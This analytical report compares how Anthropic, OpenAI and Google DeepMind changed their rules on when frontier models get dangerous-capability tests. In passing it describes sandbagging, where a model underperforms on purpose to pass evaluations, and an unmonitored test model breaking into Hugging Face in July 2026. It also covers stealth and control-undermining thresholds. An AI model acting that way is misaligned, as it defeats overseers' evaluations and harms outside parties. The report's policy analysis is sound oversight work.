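Version 3.0 has no rule requiring Anthropic to run dangerous-capability tests after a given change in a model. The closest requirement is for Anthropic to document in its Risk Reports, for each model covered, "capability and alignment evaluations", their results and any other relevant evidence. Anthropic also promised to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and gave capability evaluations as an example of how it might do so.

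Anthropic needs evaluation results for its Risk Reports, so the reporting schedule indirectly requires some testing. But the policy's wording does not require the results to be new. Suppose Anthropic tests a model at its release in January and includes the results in a February report. If the model is still on sale in August, the next report must cover it again, and Anthropic could reprint the January results. Under version 2.2, it would have had to run new tests by then. The policy now lets Anthropic decide whether to retest. It may well do so, and a report that relied on old results would look weak.

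Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping. This avoids repetition, but a model can then appear in a Risk Report based largely on its resemblance to another.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, kept the rule for public models but changed the comparison for internal ones. Version 3.0 had compared an internal model with public models. Under version 3.1, an internal model needed an analysis if it could pose significant risks beyond those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Suppose a February report covers an internal model that is far riskier than any public model, and in April staff start using a slightly better one. Version 3.0 would require a separate discussion of the April model, but version 3.1 probably wouldn't.

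That is a sensible way to avoid repetition, but Anthropic did not list it in the change log for version 3.1, which covers three other changes and minor edits for style or clarity. A reader would have to find the new comparison in the marked-up copy published alongside the policy.

Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, to request an external review of a Risk Report. Someone outside Anthropic's management can therefore start a review, but not a round of tests.

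Version 3.3, dated 26 May, bears most directly on the trigger. Anthropic said it refined its approach to "off-cycle updates", its term for analyses of individual models published between Risk Reports. The change log lists no further change to these updates in July, so the wording in version 3.4 most likely dates from May. Under that wording, Anthropic compares a newly released model with all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card, the safety test report it publishes with a new model.

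The point of comparison can now rise with each release. In the earlier example, the April model had 2.5x the effective compute of the January model, and the June model had 1.8x that of the April model. If both are released and the April model's system card discusses its risks, Anthropic only has to compare the June model with the April one. It can then treat a 4.5x advance since the last Risk Report as a 1.8x advance. The baseline also moved under Version 2.2, but only after a comprehensive assessment that had to meet stated standards. Version 3.4 sets no standard for how thorough a public analysis must be to count.

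The wording also leaves a gap about which risks Anthropic must analyse. A model joins the baseline if Anthropic has analysed its risks related to chemical and biological weapons, misalignment "or" automated research. Taken literally, the "or" means that analysing one of these is enough, though Anthropic may not have meant that.

Fewer risks can now trigger an off-cycle analysis of an internal model. Version 3.0 included chemical and biological weapons, but version 3.4 covers only misalignment and automated research. If an internal model became much better at designing chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic would not have to do an off-cycle analysis for that reason until the model's release. Anthropic gave no reason for the change in its change log. When it narrowed a security standard in May 2025, it had argued that its main concern about such weapons was large numbers of people using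 unguarded models, which doesn't describe a model only staff can use.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lets a Risk Report describe Anthropic's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after the coverage date may not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, unless Anthropic judges it significantly more capable. Anthropic wanted its reports to be more thorough than system cards without having to add recent developments at short notice.

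None of these revisions restored a numerical evaluation trigger. The capability threshold for automated AI research did still include numbers. Anthropic counted a doubling of the rate of AI progress as one sign that a model had crossed that threshold. In a footnote's example, effective compute normally grows 9x a year, with 3x from more compute and 3x from better algorithms, so doubling the rate means growth of 9 × 9 = 81x in a year. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in April and July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

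### The reasons for the change

The change log's short entry on version 3.0 describes the new policy as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to an announcement. In that announcement, Anthropic gave reasons for restructuring the policy but none specifically for dropping the 4x and six-month conditions.

Anthropic's most relevant reason was that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, because models approached them without clearly passing them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

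A test that takes longer than the gap between models is hard to fit into any schedule, but that is a better reason to change what a round of testing involves than to remove the rule on when a round is due. Anthropic could have kept the 4x condition for its quicker tests and run longer studies separately.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, made a more general case against fixed commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views. He argued that rigid commitments make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicts the future well, but that if it predicts badly, they can take up the time of the people who care most about safety and encourage staff to meet the letter of a rule while neglecting its purpose. He concluded that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought, and that policies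 that look frustratingly vague can still have a large effect.

Anthropic's trouble with the three-month deadline offers some support for this. But Karnofsky's argument is strongest where a mistaken commitment is very burdensome. In one of his main examples, the old policy would probably have required a level of security for much more capable models that he thought Anthropic could not reach in time without pausing development, potentially for years. A badly chosen testing multiple does much less harm. If 4x is too small, the company runs some unnecessary tests, and if it is too large, staff can order extra ones, as the Responsible Scaling Officer already could under version 2.2. Anthropic could have kept the numbers as a minimum and used judgment to add tests.

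Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, gave their own opinions of the new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). They valued the Risk Reports, especially because they cover internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. They knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. But they objected that the new system still relied largely on self-reporting, with Anthropic judging its own progress and choosing what to redact. The same objection applies to "significantly more capable", a phrase that Anthropic both interprets and applies. Williams and Freund did not make this connection, and their list of six changes does not include the loss of the 4x and six-month conditions.

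Other critics focused on Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. One of their arguments also applies to the trigger for new tests. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to acting on a condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. Anthropic could always have removed the 4x figure, and eventually it did, but it had to publish a new policy with the board's approval to do so. It can change its reading of "significantly" without publishing anything.

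## What did OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite put in place of its 2x trigger?

OpenAI dropped its compute multiple ten months before Anthropic dropped its own. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, contains neither the 2x trigger nor the term "effective compute". It instead describes which releases and updates need testing, and sets out two levels of tests. Automated tests come first, and slower, expert-led tests follow if an internal group asks for them.

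The rewrite also removed the 2x figures that OpenAI's first framework, the Beta, had used to describe two of its risk levels. Version 2 no longer uses a number to set when to test, but one of its capability thresholds still includes one. One sign that a model has reached the "Critical" level in AI self-improvement is that it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

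### The two texts compared

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" | Any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses |
| Growth in effective compute | More than 2x | No mention |
| New methods | "major algorithmic breakthrough" | No mention |
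| Stage | Before, during and after training | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts and threat models justify it |
| Version of the model | Base models, and versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse | A version that almost never refuses, with fine-tuning where the expected access calls for it |
| Regular report on risk levels | Monthly, unless OpenAI changes the schedule | None |
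| Who settles doubtful cases | No one named | Safety Advisory Group |

The Beta required OpenAI to test a model when it changed, while version 2 requires a test when OpenAI plans to deploy a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability for which it has not yet prepared safeguards. The new standard works better for a model just short of a capability threshold, because it calls for a test however little the model has grown. But OpenAI has to estimate how close the model is to the threshold before testing it, either from an earlier model's results or from a forecast.

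The biggest loss is in testing during training. If a training run took a model to 10x its predecessor's effective compute, the Beta's 2x rule called for tests at 2x, 4x and 8x. Version 2 calls for tests before the finished model's release, and for earlier ones only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. In that case, OpenAI chooses an "appropriate checkpoint", a saved copy of the partly trained model, to test. The introduction to version 2 leaves out the severe-risk condition and states that OpenAI tests models both before deployment "and during development".

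OpenAI listed twelve key changes in an appendix, but none mentions the 2x figure, the algorithmic breakthroughs or the tests during training. Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on this list because it was incomplete. He and Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, both reviewed the new text closely, but neither mentioned that the 2x trigger was gone.

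### Which systems need tests, and who decides

OpenAI gave four examples of deployments that version 2 covers. Nearly every one contains a word that someone has to interpret.

| What version 2 covers | Words that call for a judgment |
|---|---|
| Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally | "frontier" |
| Any agentic system that is a substantial increase in the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI uses | "substantial", "significant" |
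| Any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions (such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant new features) that leaves its reports no longer reasonably applicable | "significant" (twice), "reasonably" |
| Incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability | "unexpectedly", "significant" |

An agentic system carries out tasks in many steps, usually with tools. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. The general standard adds the word "plausible", and the rule on tests during development adds "justified", "potentially" and "appropriate".

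Stein-Perlman welcomed this wide scope, but it has a gap for models that OpenAI does not release. The first example covers only models meant for outside users and the second covers only agents, so neither covers an internal model that is not an agent. The general standard may still cover such a model, because OpenAI presents the four cases only as examples.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, who objected to the focus on "frontier" models. She said companies had used technical definitions of the word as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations, as OpenAI had just done with GPT-4.1.

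The fourth example is partly circular. OpenAI has to know that an update brought an unexpectedly large gain before the example triggers tests for dangerous gains. Ordinary product tests might reveal such a gain, but a model can improve at hacking without improving much at the things customers ask for. The word "unexpectedly" also excludes large gains that OpenAI had planned.

Small updates can also add up. Five updates that each raise effective compute by 15% multiply it by 1.15^5, or just over 2x. The Beta called for tests after the fifth update, assuming OpenAI counted from the last model it had tested. Under version 2, each of the five could be modest and expected, so none would fit the fourth example. OpenAI would then have to notice that the five together had brought the model within plausible reach of a capability threshold.

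A footnote makes tests of derived models even less likely. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the "High" level, a version that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses by storing the weights less precisely) will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that it has become significantly more capable. This is sensible for compression, which rarely adds ability, but less so for fine-tuning, which is often meant to add some. OpenAI didn't specify whether "safety measures" includes tests.

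The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether version 2 covers a model. This is clearer than the Beta, under which the group existed but OpenAI had not named anyone to decide whether a change was "non-trivial". However, the group only decides cases that someone raises, and staff who are sure that an update is minor have no reason to raise it.

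The group is also not independent of OpenAI's leadership. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and chair and can make decisions without it. The board of directors can reverse those decisions. All this was broadly true under the Beta, but the group's opinion now matters more to testing because OpenAI no longer has a numerical trigger that applies regardless of what the members think.

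### Automated tests first, experts second

OpenAI calls its automated tests Scalable Evaluations. They measure proxies, tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability because nobody can safely test the ability itself. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has "pre-determined" to mean that a model may have reached a capability threshold, which is the dangerous ability the test is meant to detect.

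The expert-led tests, called Deep Dives, check whether the automated tests' results are correct. They can include attempts by human specialists to get dangerous help from a model, laboratory studies in biology, and assessments by outside organisations.

Every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for a Deep Dive.

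OpenAI sets scores in advance but did not publish them in the framework, and reaching one does not automatically lead to a Deep Dive. OpenAI says a Deep Dive is appropriate if the group "needs additional evidence". The group keeps this discretion even when the automated results suggest that a model is near the Critical level, the more dangerous of the two.

The wording constrains the group slightly. OpenAI describes the group clearing a model without further work only where the automated tests "did not cross their indicative thresholds", which implies that a model with higher scores needs either safeguards or a closer look. But OpenAI introduces the options with "These can include", and says elsewhere that the decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the group could still clear a high-scoring model without either.

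Anthropic had adopted a two-stage design six months earlier. Its first stage measured how much a model had advanced in general, which is weak evidence of danger. OpenAI's first stage is better because it tests for signs of the dangerous abilities themselves. But Anthropic published a numerical trigger for its second stage, and a 4x rise required that stage whether or not anyone at the company thought it necessary.

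OpenAI says it wants tests with high precision, meaning that few of their alarms are false, and high recall, meaning that they miss few dangerous models. Recall matters more for a first-stage test, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary Deep Dive, while a miss may mean that nobody investigates further. The indicative thresholds set the balance between the two. Higher thresholds would mean fewer Deep Dives and more misses, and readers of version 2 could not tell whether OpenAI had set them high.

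In August 2026, OpenAI described a case in which both kinds of evidence mattered. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations of Astra, then an unreleased model, had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity over a few days. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not use the terms Scalable Evaluation or Deep Dive, but the case suggests that expert judgment can follow quickly when the first results are alarming enough.

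### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave no reason for removing the 2x figure, but it explained why it wanted automated tests. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, the company said that advances in reasoning (training a model to work through a problem at length before it answers) allowed it to improve models more often, and "sometimes without major new training runs". Its tests therefore had to keep up with a faster pace of releases.

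This explanation suggests two problems with the old trigger. If new abilities arrive without a large increase in training compute, a rule that requires tests only after compute doubles may leave them untested. If releases are frequent, a company can't run a months-long expert study before each one.

Despite both points, OpenAI could have kept the 2x rule for large training runs, where it still made sense, and added automated tests, since the Beta's general standard already covered non-trivial gains of any origin. It more likely dropped the rule because the rule no longer described what OpenAI did. The company listed six releases for which it had already published test results: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. It was evidently organising its published testing around releases while the Beta was still in force.

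### Can more frequent tests make up for the lost number?

For models that OpenAI releases, tests at each release can probably replace the 2x trigger. When releases are frequent, these tests happen more often than a 2x rule would require. That rule alone would have required six rounds of tests only if effective compute had risen at least 64-fold over the period, and two of the six releases, Operator and deep research, were agents that put existing kinds of model to new uses. Tests at each release also detect gains from reasoning and tools, which a measure based on text prediction would mostly miss.

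If automated tests take little effort, they also weaken the original case for a trigger, which was that tests took too long to repeat after every change. OpenAI could run them on every update and at regular checkpoints during training, and nobody would have to decide what counts as "substantial". But Version 2 commits OpenAI to running them only on covered models, so it keeps the judgment calls that automation could have made unnecessary. The tests do still take some effort. OpenAI wants to run them with the best available tools and on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and making that version may take separate work.

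More automated tests are a poor substitute for experts near a capability threshold. Mowshowitz accepted that automation was inevitable at OpenAI's scale, but argued that it should complement Deep Dives and never replace them where there was any doubt. One of his worries was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research topic and proposes using cautious estimates to account for it. Repeating a test doesn't help much, because if a model can sandbag it once, or if it omits an important skill, the next run will probably produce the same wrong result.

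Mowshowitz also suggested, in effect, a different trigger. A test result holds only under certain conditions, such as no fine-tuning by customers, a particular set of safeguards and tools of a given quality. He wanted OpenAI to state those conditions with each result and to test again when any of them no longer held. OpenAI's third example, on changed deployment conditions, partly does this. If OpenAI published the conditions, the rule would be fairly precise without measuring compute, and it would cover improvements in tools, which the 2x figure did not.

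Version 2 has no rule that makes test results expire. OpenAI acknowledges that a single round of tests gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. It promises to watch for such advances and reassess its tests "as needed". Anthropic's policy at the time required a new assessment after six months even if the model had not changed.

Stein-Perlman thought the lower bound didn't serve the tests' purpose, which is to show that a model can't do more than a certain amount. He wanted OpenAI to add a safety buffer to its results by estimating how much better the model would do with better prompting or tests. He also found that version 2 hardly mentioned forecasting, which OpenAI had relied on in the Beta instead of a numerical buffer.

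Stein-Perlman disliked the requirement to finish testing before deployment, because OpenAI had rushed tests in the past to avoid delaying a release. With a buffer, a company could test somewhat earlier and still be confident in the released model. One disadvantage of tying tests to releases is that it concentrates them in the weeks when staff are under the most pressure to finish. A rule based on growth during training would have spread them out.

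### Fine-tuned versions

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn quoted him as writing that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still glad that the company had updated the framework, and pointed out that it was not strictly obliged to.

For these tests, OpenAI had promised in the Beta to fine-tune models for harm itself, creating versions "designed for the particular misuse vector", for instance a model with extra training in biology and no safeguards. The aim was to find the worst that a determined attacker could get from the model. A trigger only determines when a test happens, and even a test run on time can miss an existing danger if it uses a less capable version.

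In version 2, OpenAI still promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, but whether it fine-tunes the model further depends on how much access users will have. Its example is a model whose weights it plans to release. This is somewhat reasonable, since people who can only send questions to a model through OpenAI's servers can't retrain it freely. But someone could steal the weights, and OpenAI lets some customers fine-tune its models, though version 2 counts enabling fine-tuning as a change that may require new tests.

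Adler was right about the text, and "quietly" was fair, because OpenAI's list of changes says only that version 2 gives "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities. Stein-Perlman added that OpenAI had ignored its promise to test fine-tuned versions while that promise was in force. If so, removing the promise made less difference in practice, but OpenAI's remaining commitments are also harder to rely on. Goldman and Kahn reported no reply from OpenAI.

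### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

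The attack shows the weakness of using an estimate to decide in advance which models need close attention. Version 2's rule on tests during development relies on the same kind of estimate. But the attack is not evidence that a 2x trigger would have helped, because OpenAI was already running tests when it happened. The company's containment and monitoring of the model failed.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Constantin called this a rewrite and reported that, according to OpenAI, most of the framework dated from December 2023. However, in April 2025 OpenAI had replaced the rules on when to test.

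OpenAI's August announcement described a trigger for monitoring but set no new one for dangerous-capability tests. Automated systems must now monitor all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model). This rule applies during training, where version 2's testing rule is weakest. It compares new models with a fixed reference, as Anthropic's promise about models beyond Opus 4.5 did. OpenAI did not explain how it decides whether a model is as capable as Sol.

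In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It does not appear to have published a version 3 by the start of December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model on 1 September and linked to the April 2025 update. Two months later, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

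OpenAI has since shown interest in a different number, perplexity. Around the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that they suggested defining the levels partly by perplexity, which they described as their closest approximation to a model's IQ.

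Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so the proposal would bring back the measurement that Anthropic once suggested for tracking effective compute. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning it is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means a better model. A perplexity level could work as an evaluation trigger, since a company can't show that its safeguards are sufficient without testing the model, but for now it is a proposal and not a rule in OpenAI's framework.

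It also has the old weakness. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI cited those improvements in April 2025 when it explained why it needed to test more often.

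## How did Google DeepMind's testing rule change after its first framework?

Google DeepMind was the first of the three companies to drop its compute multiple. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 4 February 2025, contains neither the 6x figure nor the three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI dropped its 2x trigger ten weeks later, and Anthropic dropped its 4x trigger about a year later. Google DeepMind rewrote its testing rule twice more, in version 3.0 (22 September 2025) and version 3.1 (17 April 2026).

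Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. It is the newest on Google DeepMind's list of versions, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) was still describing that version's changes on 23 September 2026.

### The wording of each version

| | Operative words | Change that calls for tests | Time interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, May 2024 | "are aiming to evaluate" | 6x in effective compute | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
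| Version 2.0, February 2025 | "intend to evaluate" | "exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models" | "regularly" |
| Version 3.0, September 2025 | "conduct a risk assessment" | First external deployment, then "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | None |
| Version 3.1, April 2026 | "conduct a critical capability assessment" | First external deployment, then a material increase that could also undermine the case for accepting the model's risks | None |

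In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it intended to evaluate its "most powerful frontier models regularly", and to evaluate any that might represent an exceptional increase in capabilities. It would assess risks before and during training "where appropriate". It defined none of these terms. Testing once a year would count as regular, and "exceptional" is a high bar because each generation of models usually improves a great deal on the last.

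Version 3.0 ties testing to releases. Google DeepMind conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and another for any later version that is materially better. Staff use general evaluations, such as tests of coding and reasoning, to decide whether a version meets that standard. This duty ends when Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one, so an older model still in use could improve without another assessment.

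Version 3.1 removed that time limit and named the full round of tests a critical capability assessment and the preliminary check a material capability change assessment. Google DeepMind conducts the preliminary check when a post-training run ends. A later version of a model needs the full round only if it meets two conditions: it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

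The second condition makes the rule narrower. Suppose a new version of a model is much better at translation and no better at anything else. Version 3.0 called for a further risk assessment, although Google could reuse any steps that were still appropriate. Under version 3.1, Google can decide that translation has no bearing on its safety argument and skip the full round. That saves work, but Google makes the decision before running the full tests. It "may" run lighter versions of them to confirm that the model is still below the dangerous levels, but doesn't have to.

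Version 3.1 is stricter about the point of comparison, because Google compares each new model version with the last one that went through a critical capability assessment. Small updates therefore can't add up unnoticed, as they can under OpenAI's framework. The check also considers the model's size, its origin, the kinds of data it handles and its benchmark scores. Size is part of effective compute, so Google still uses part of the old measure as evidence, but without a set multiple.

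A footnote adds an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google may skip the assessment if its governance body decides that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. This is a reasonable way to handle an untested model because the body has to assume the model is dangerous, though someone still has to judge how much harm a few testers could cause.

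The largest gap concerns models that only Google's staff use. Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", on various checkpoints, but it doesn't require full tests of an internal model at any set point. This matters most for automated AI research, where the danger can arise inside the company. Version 3.1 requires Google to approve the remaining risk before any high-risk internal use of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level for AI research, but it doesn't say when Google must check whether a model has reached one. Google may rely partly on evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work, which it is well placed to observe, but only once staff are using the model.

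### How alert thresholds work

All four versions use what Google DeepMind calls early warning evaluations. Staff work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, build tests for the abilities it would need, and run them on a model with suitable tools. In version 1.0, a model that came too close to a Critical Capability Level would meet a "pass" condition. Version 2.0 renamed this the "alert threshold". A model that meets it may reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

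When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of tighter security around the model's weights and safeguards against misuse.

Google DeepMind has changed what a response plan might include. In version 1.0 of its framework, it wrote that if safeguards weren't ready it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, the plan "may involve" such a hold. The descriptions of response plans in versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold. These versions instead set conditions for accepting a model's risks. Google can't release a model at a critical level to outside users until a governance body has reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. For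 misuse risks, development can continue without deployment safeguards if Google considers its security adequate.

Version 3.1 also allows Google to change the alert threshold as part of its response plan, if the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. A threshold that triggers an alert much too early should be changed, but Google would be changing it after a model had reached it, when a higher threshold would also be convenient.

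### Whether the buffer holds without a fixed interval

The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. Version 1.0 set both the buffer and the interval between tests at 6x in effective compute. Version 2.0 gave no size for either. In it, Google DeepMind wrote that it "may" test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. This wording is still in version 3.1.

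In versions 3.0 and 3.1, the check for material increases partly replaces the fixed interval. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units on a capability measure, and the alert threshold is 400. The company tests a version at 390 units and finds nothing. If it treats a 1.3x improvement as material, the next full test comes at 507 units, above the alert threshold but below the dangerous level. If it doesn't recognise an improvement as material until 1.6x, the next test comes at 624 units, when the model is already dangerous.

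The buffer therefore depends on how large a gain Google DeepMind treats as immaterial, and the company has not published a figure. The buffer also depends on general benchmark scores rising along with dangerous abilities. A model that became much better at planning a cyberattack but only slightly better at ordinary coding might not get a full test. According to the glossary in version 3.1, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels, which leaves little room for a gain that the preliminary check misses.

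The check after post-training compares versions that come mainly from the same training run. A model from a new run may be far more capable than its predecessor, and the first full assessment that Google DeepMind promises comes before external release. By then, the model could have passed both the alert threshold and the critical level. Google would find out in time to protect the public from misuse of the released model, but perhaps too late to protect the weights from theft during training. Version 1.0 was better suited to this case because its 6x rule could require a test partway through a run.

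The alert threshold has become less numerical. Version 3.0 allowed Google DeepMind to base the threshold for AI research on information about its own progress instead of test scores. Version 3.1 allows expert assessments and other information to count towards any alert threshold. Experts may notice something that a test misses, but nobody can calculate in advance when their assessments will meet the threshold.

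### What Tracked Capability Levels changed

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a second set of capability thresholds, for "significant but not severe" harm. There are two so far. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack that causes significant harm. A model reaches the second if it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its own situation, that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

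These levels mainly affect what Google must do after a test. The critical capability assessment is still due at the same times, but it now also checks whether a model has reached a tracked level. If it has, Google must assess the remaining risk and apply proportionate safeguards, but doesn't need the safety case that a critical level requires. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already uses the new levels, separately assessing the critical and tracked levels for these weapons.

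Tracked levels can still affect timing in two ways. First, a later version of a model needs the full tests if its gains could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risks, and a smaller gain is enough to do that when there is a lower level to reach. Second, Google DeepMind promises "periodic" assessments of misalignment risk once a model has reached the stealth level. This restores a time-based rule without stating an interval, and the assessments may draw on evidence other than new capability tests.

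Tracked levels are different from alert thresholds, though both lie below the critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, explains that an alert threshold is a sign that a model may be approaching a critical level, whereas a tracked level is a capability threshold in its own right. Google DeepMind defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so it doesn't promise a similar warning before a model reaches a tracked level.

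The reviewer welcomed the tracked levels because they require action before a risk becomes severe, but found their definitions vague. The weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google DeepMind doesn't explain. It is also unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level.

The stealth level is defined in almost the same words as a Critical Capability Level in version 2.0. Version 3.0 kept that level only as an illustration, with no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 moved it down a tier but attached an actual process to it. Version 3.1 also dropped a higher level, for models that could undermine human control even while Google monitored their reasoning.

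### The reasons Google DeepMind gave

Google DeepMind has not explained in any of its announcements why it dropped the 6x and three-month figures. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which accompanied version 2.0, gives reasons for the new security recommendations, the stricter review of safeguards and the new material on deceptive models, but doesn't mention how often the company will test. Footnotes in version 2.0 explain why the company removed a risk category and replaced its old tiers of deployment safeguards, but not why it dropped the figures.

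The figures had been in the framework for less than nine months. In the February announcement, Google DeepMind said it had used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0, but did not say whether it had ever scheduled a test by the 6x rule or whether the rule had caused any difficulty. Anthropic, by contrast, had published an account of its trouble with three-month testing.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They promised more detail on risk assessment and cited lessons from earlier versions, without saying what those lessons were. For version 3.1, the company only added a short note to the same page, saying that tracked levels would help it spot "less extreme risks sooner".

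Flynn and colleagues also wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions of the critical levels, but version 3.0 removed numbers from them. In version 2.0, one critical level for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and one for cyberattacks required a tenfold cut in cost or resources. Version 3.0 refers instead to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new cyberattack definition may be closer to what Google DeepMind cares about, since it refers to added harm rather than the attacker's costs. But both new definitions are harder to apply consistently, and staff need to be able to recognise a critical level to set an alert threshold that warns of it.

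### How much commitment was lost

Google DeepMind's wording became firmer as it dropped the numerical testing intervals. A company that is "aiming to" test every 6x can miss a test without breaking a promise, and "intend to" is about as weak. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 use the unhedged "we conduct" and tie testing to an identifiable event, the first external release, so a general public release without an assessment would plainly contradict the text.

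Version 2.0 was the least firm of the four versions because it said that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.0 dropped that condition, but neither it nor version 3.1 restored the tests that growth during training would have required or those due after a period of fine-tuning. The only fixed interval left applies to the framework itself, which Google DeepMind promised in version 3.0 to update, and in version 3.1 to review, at least once a year.

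Mowshowitz thought version 2.0 was better than 1.0 overall, but he considered the loss of the two figures a step back. He had thought 6x too infrequent, and he accepted that a rigid rule would sometimes be foolish. He still wanted hard commitments on testing, because he didn't think there was enough trust in the companies to do without them. Google DeepMind had never made a hard commitment, since it was only "aiming to" meet the 6x figure, but the stated aim at least gave people a figure to ask about.

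The GovAI reviewer's praise for version 3.1 comes closest to an outside defence of the current rule. The reviewer found it easier to see when and how Google reassesses new versions of a model, but said the framework still relied on internal judgment with little external accountability. The framework doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. It also names no internal councils, whereas version 2.0 named three as examples of the bodies that would approve response plans, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

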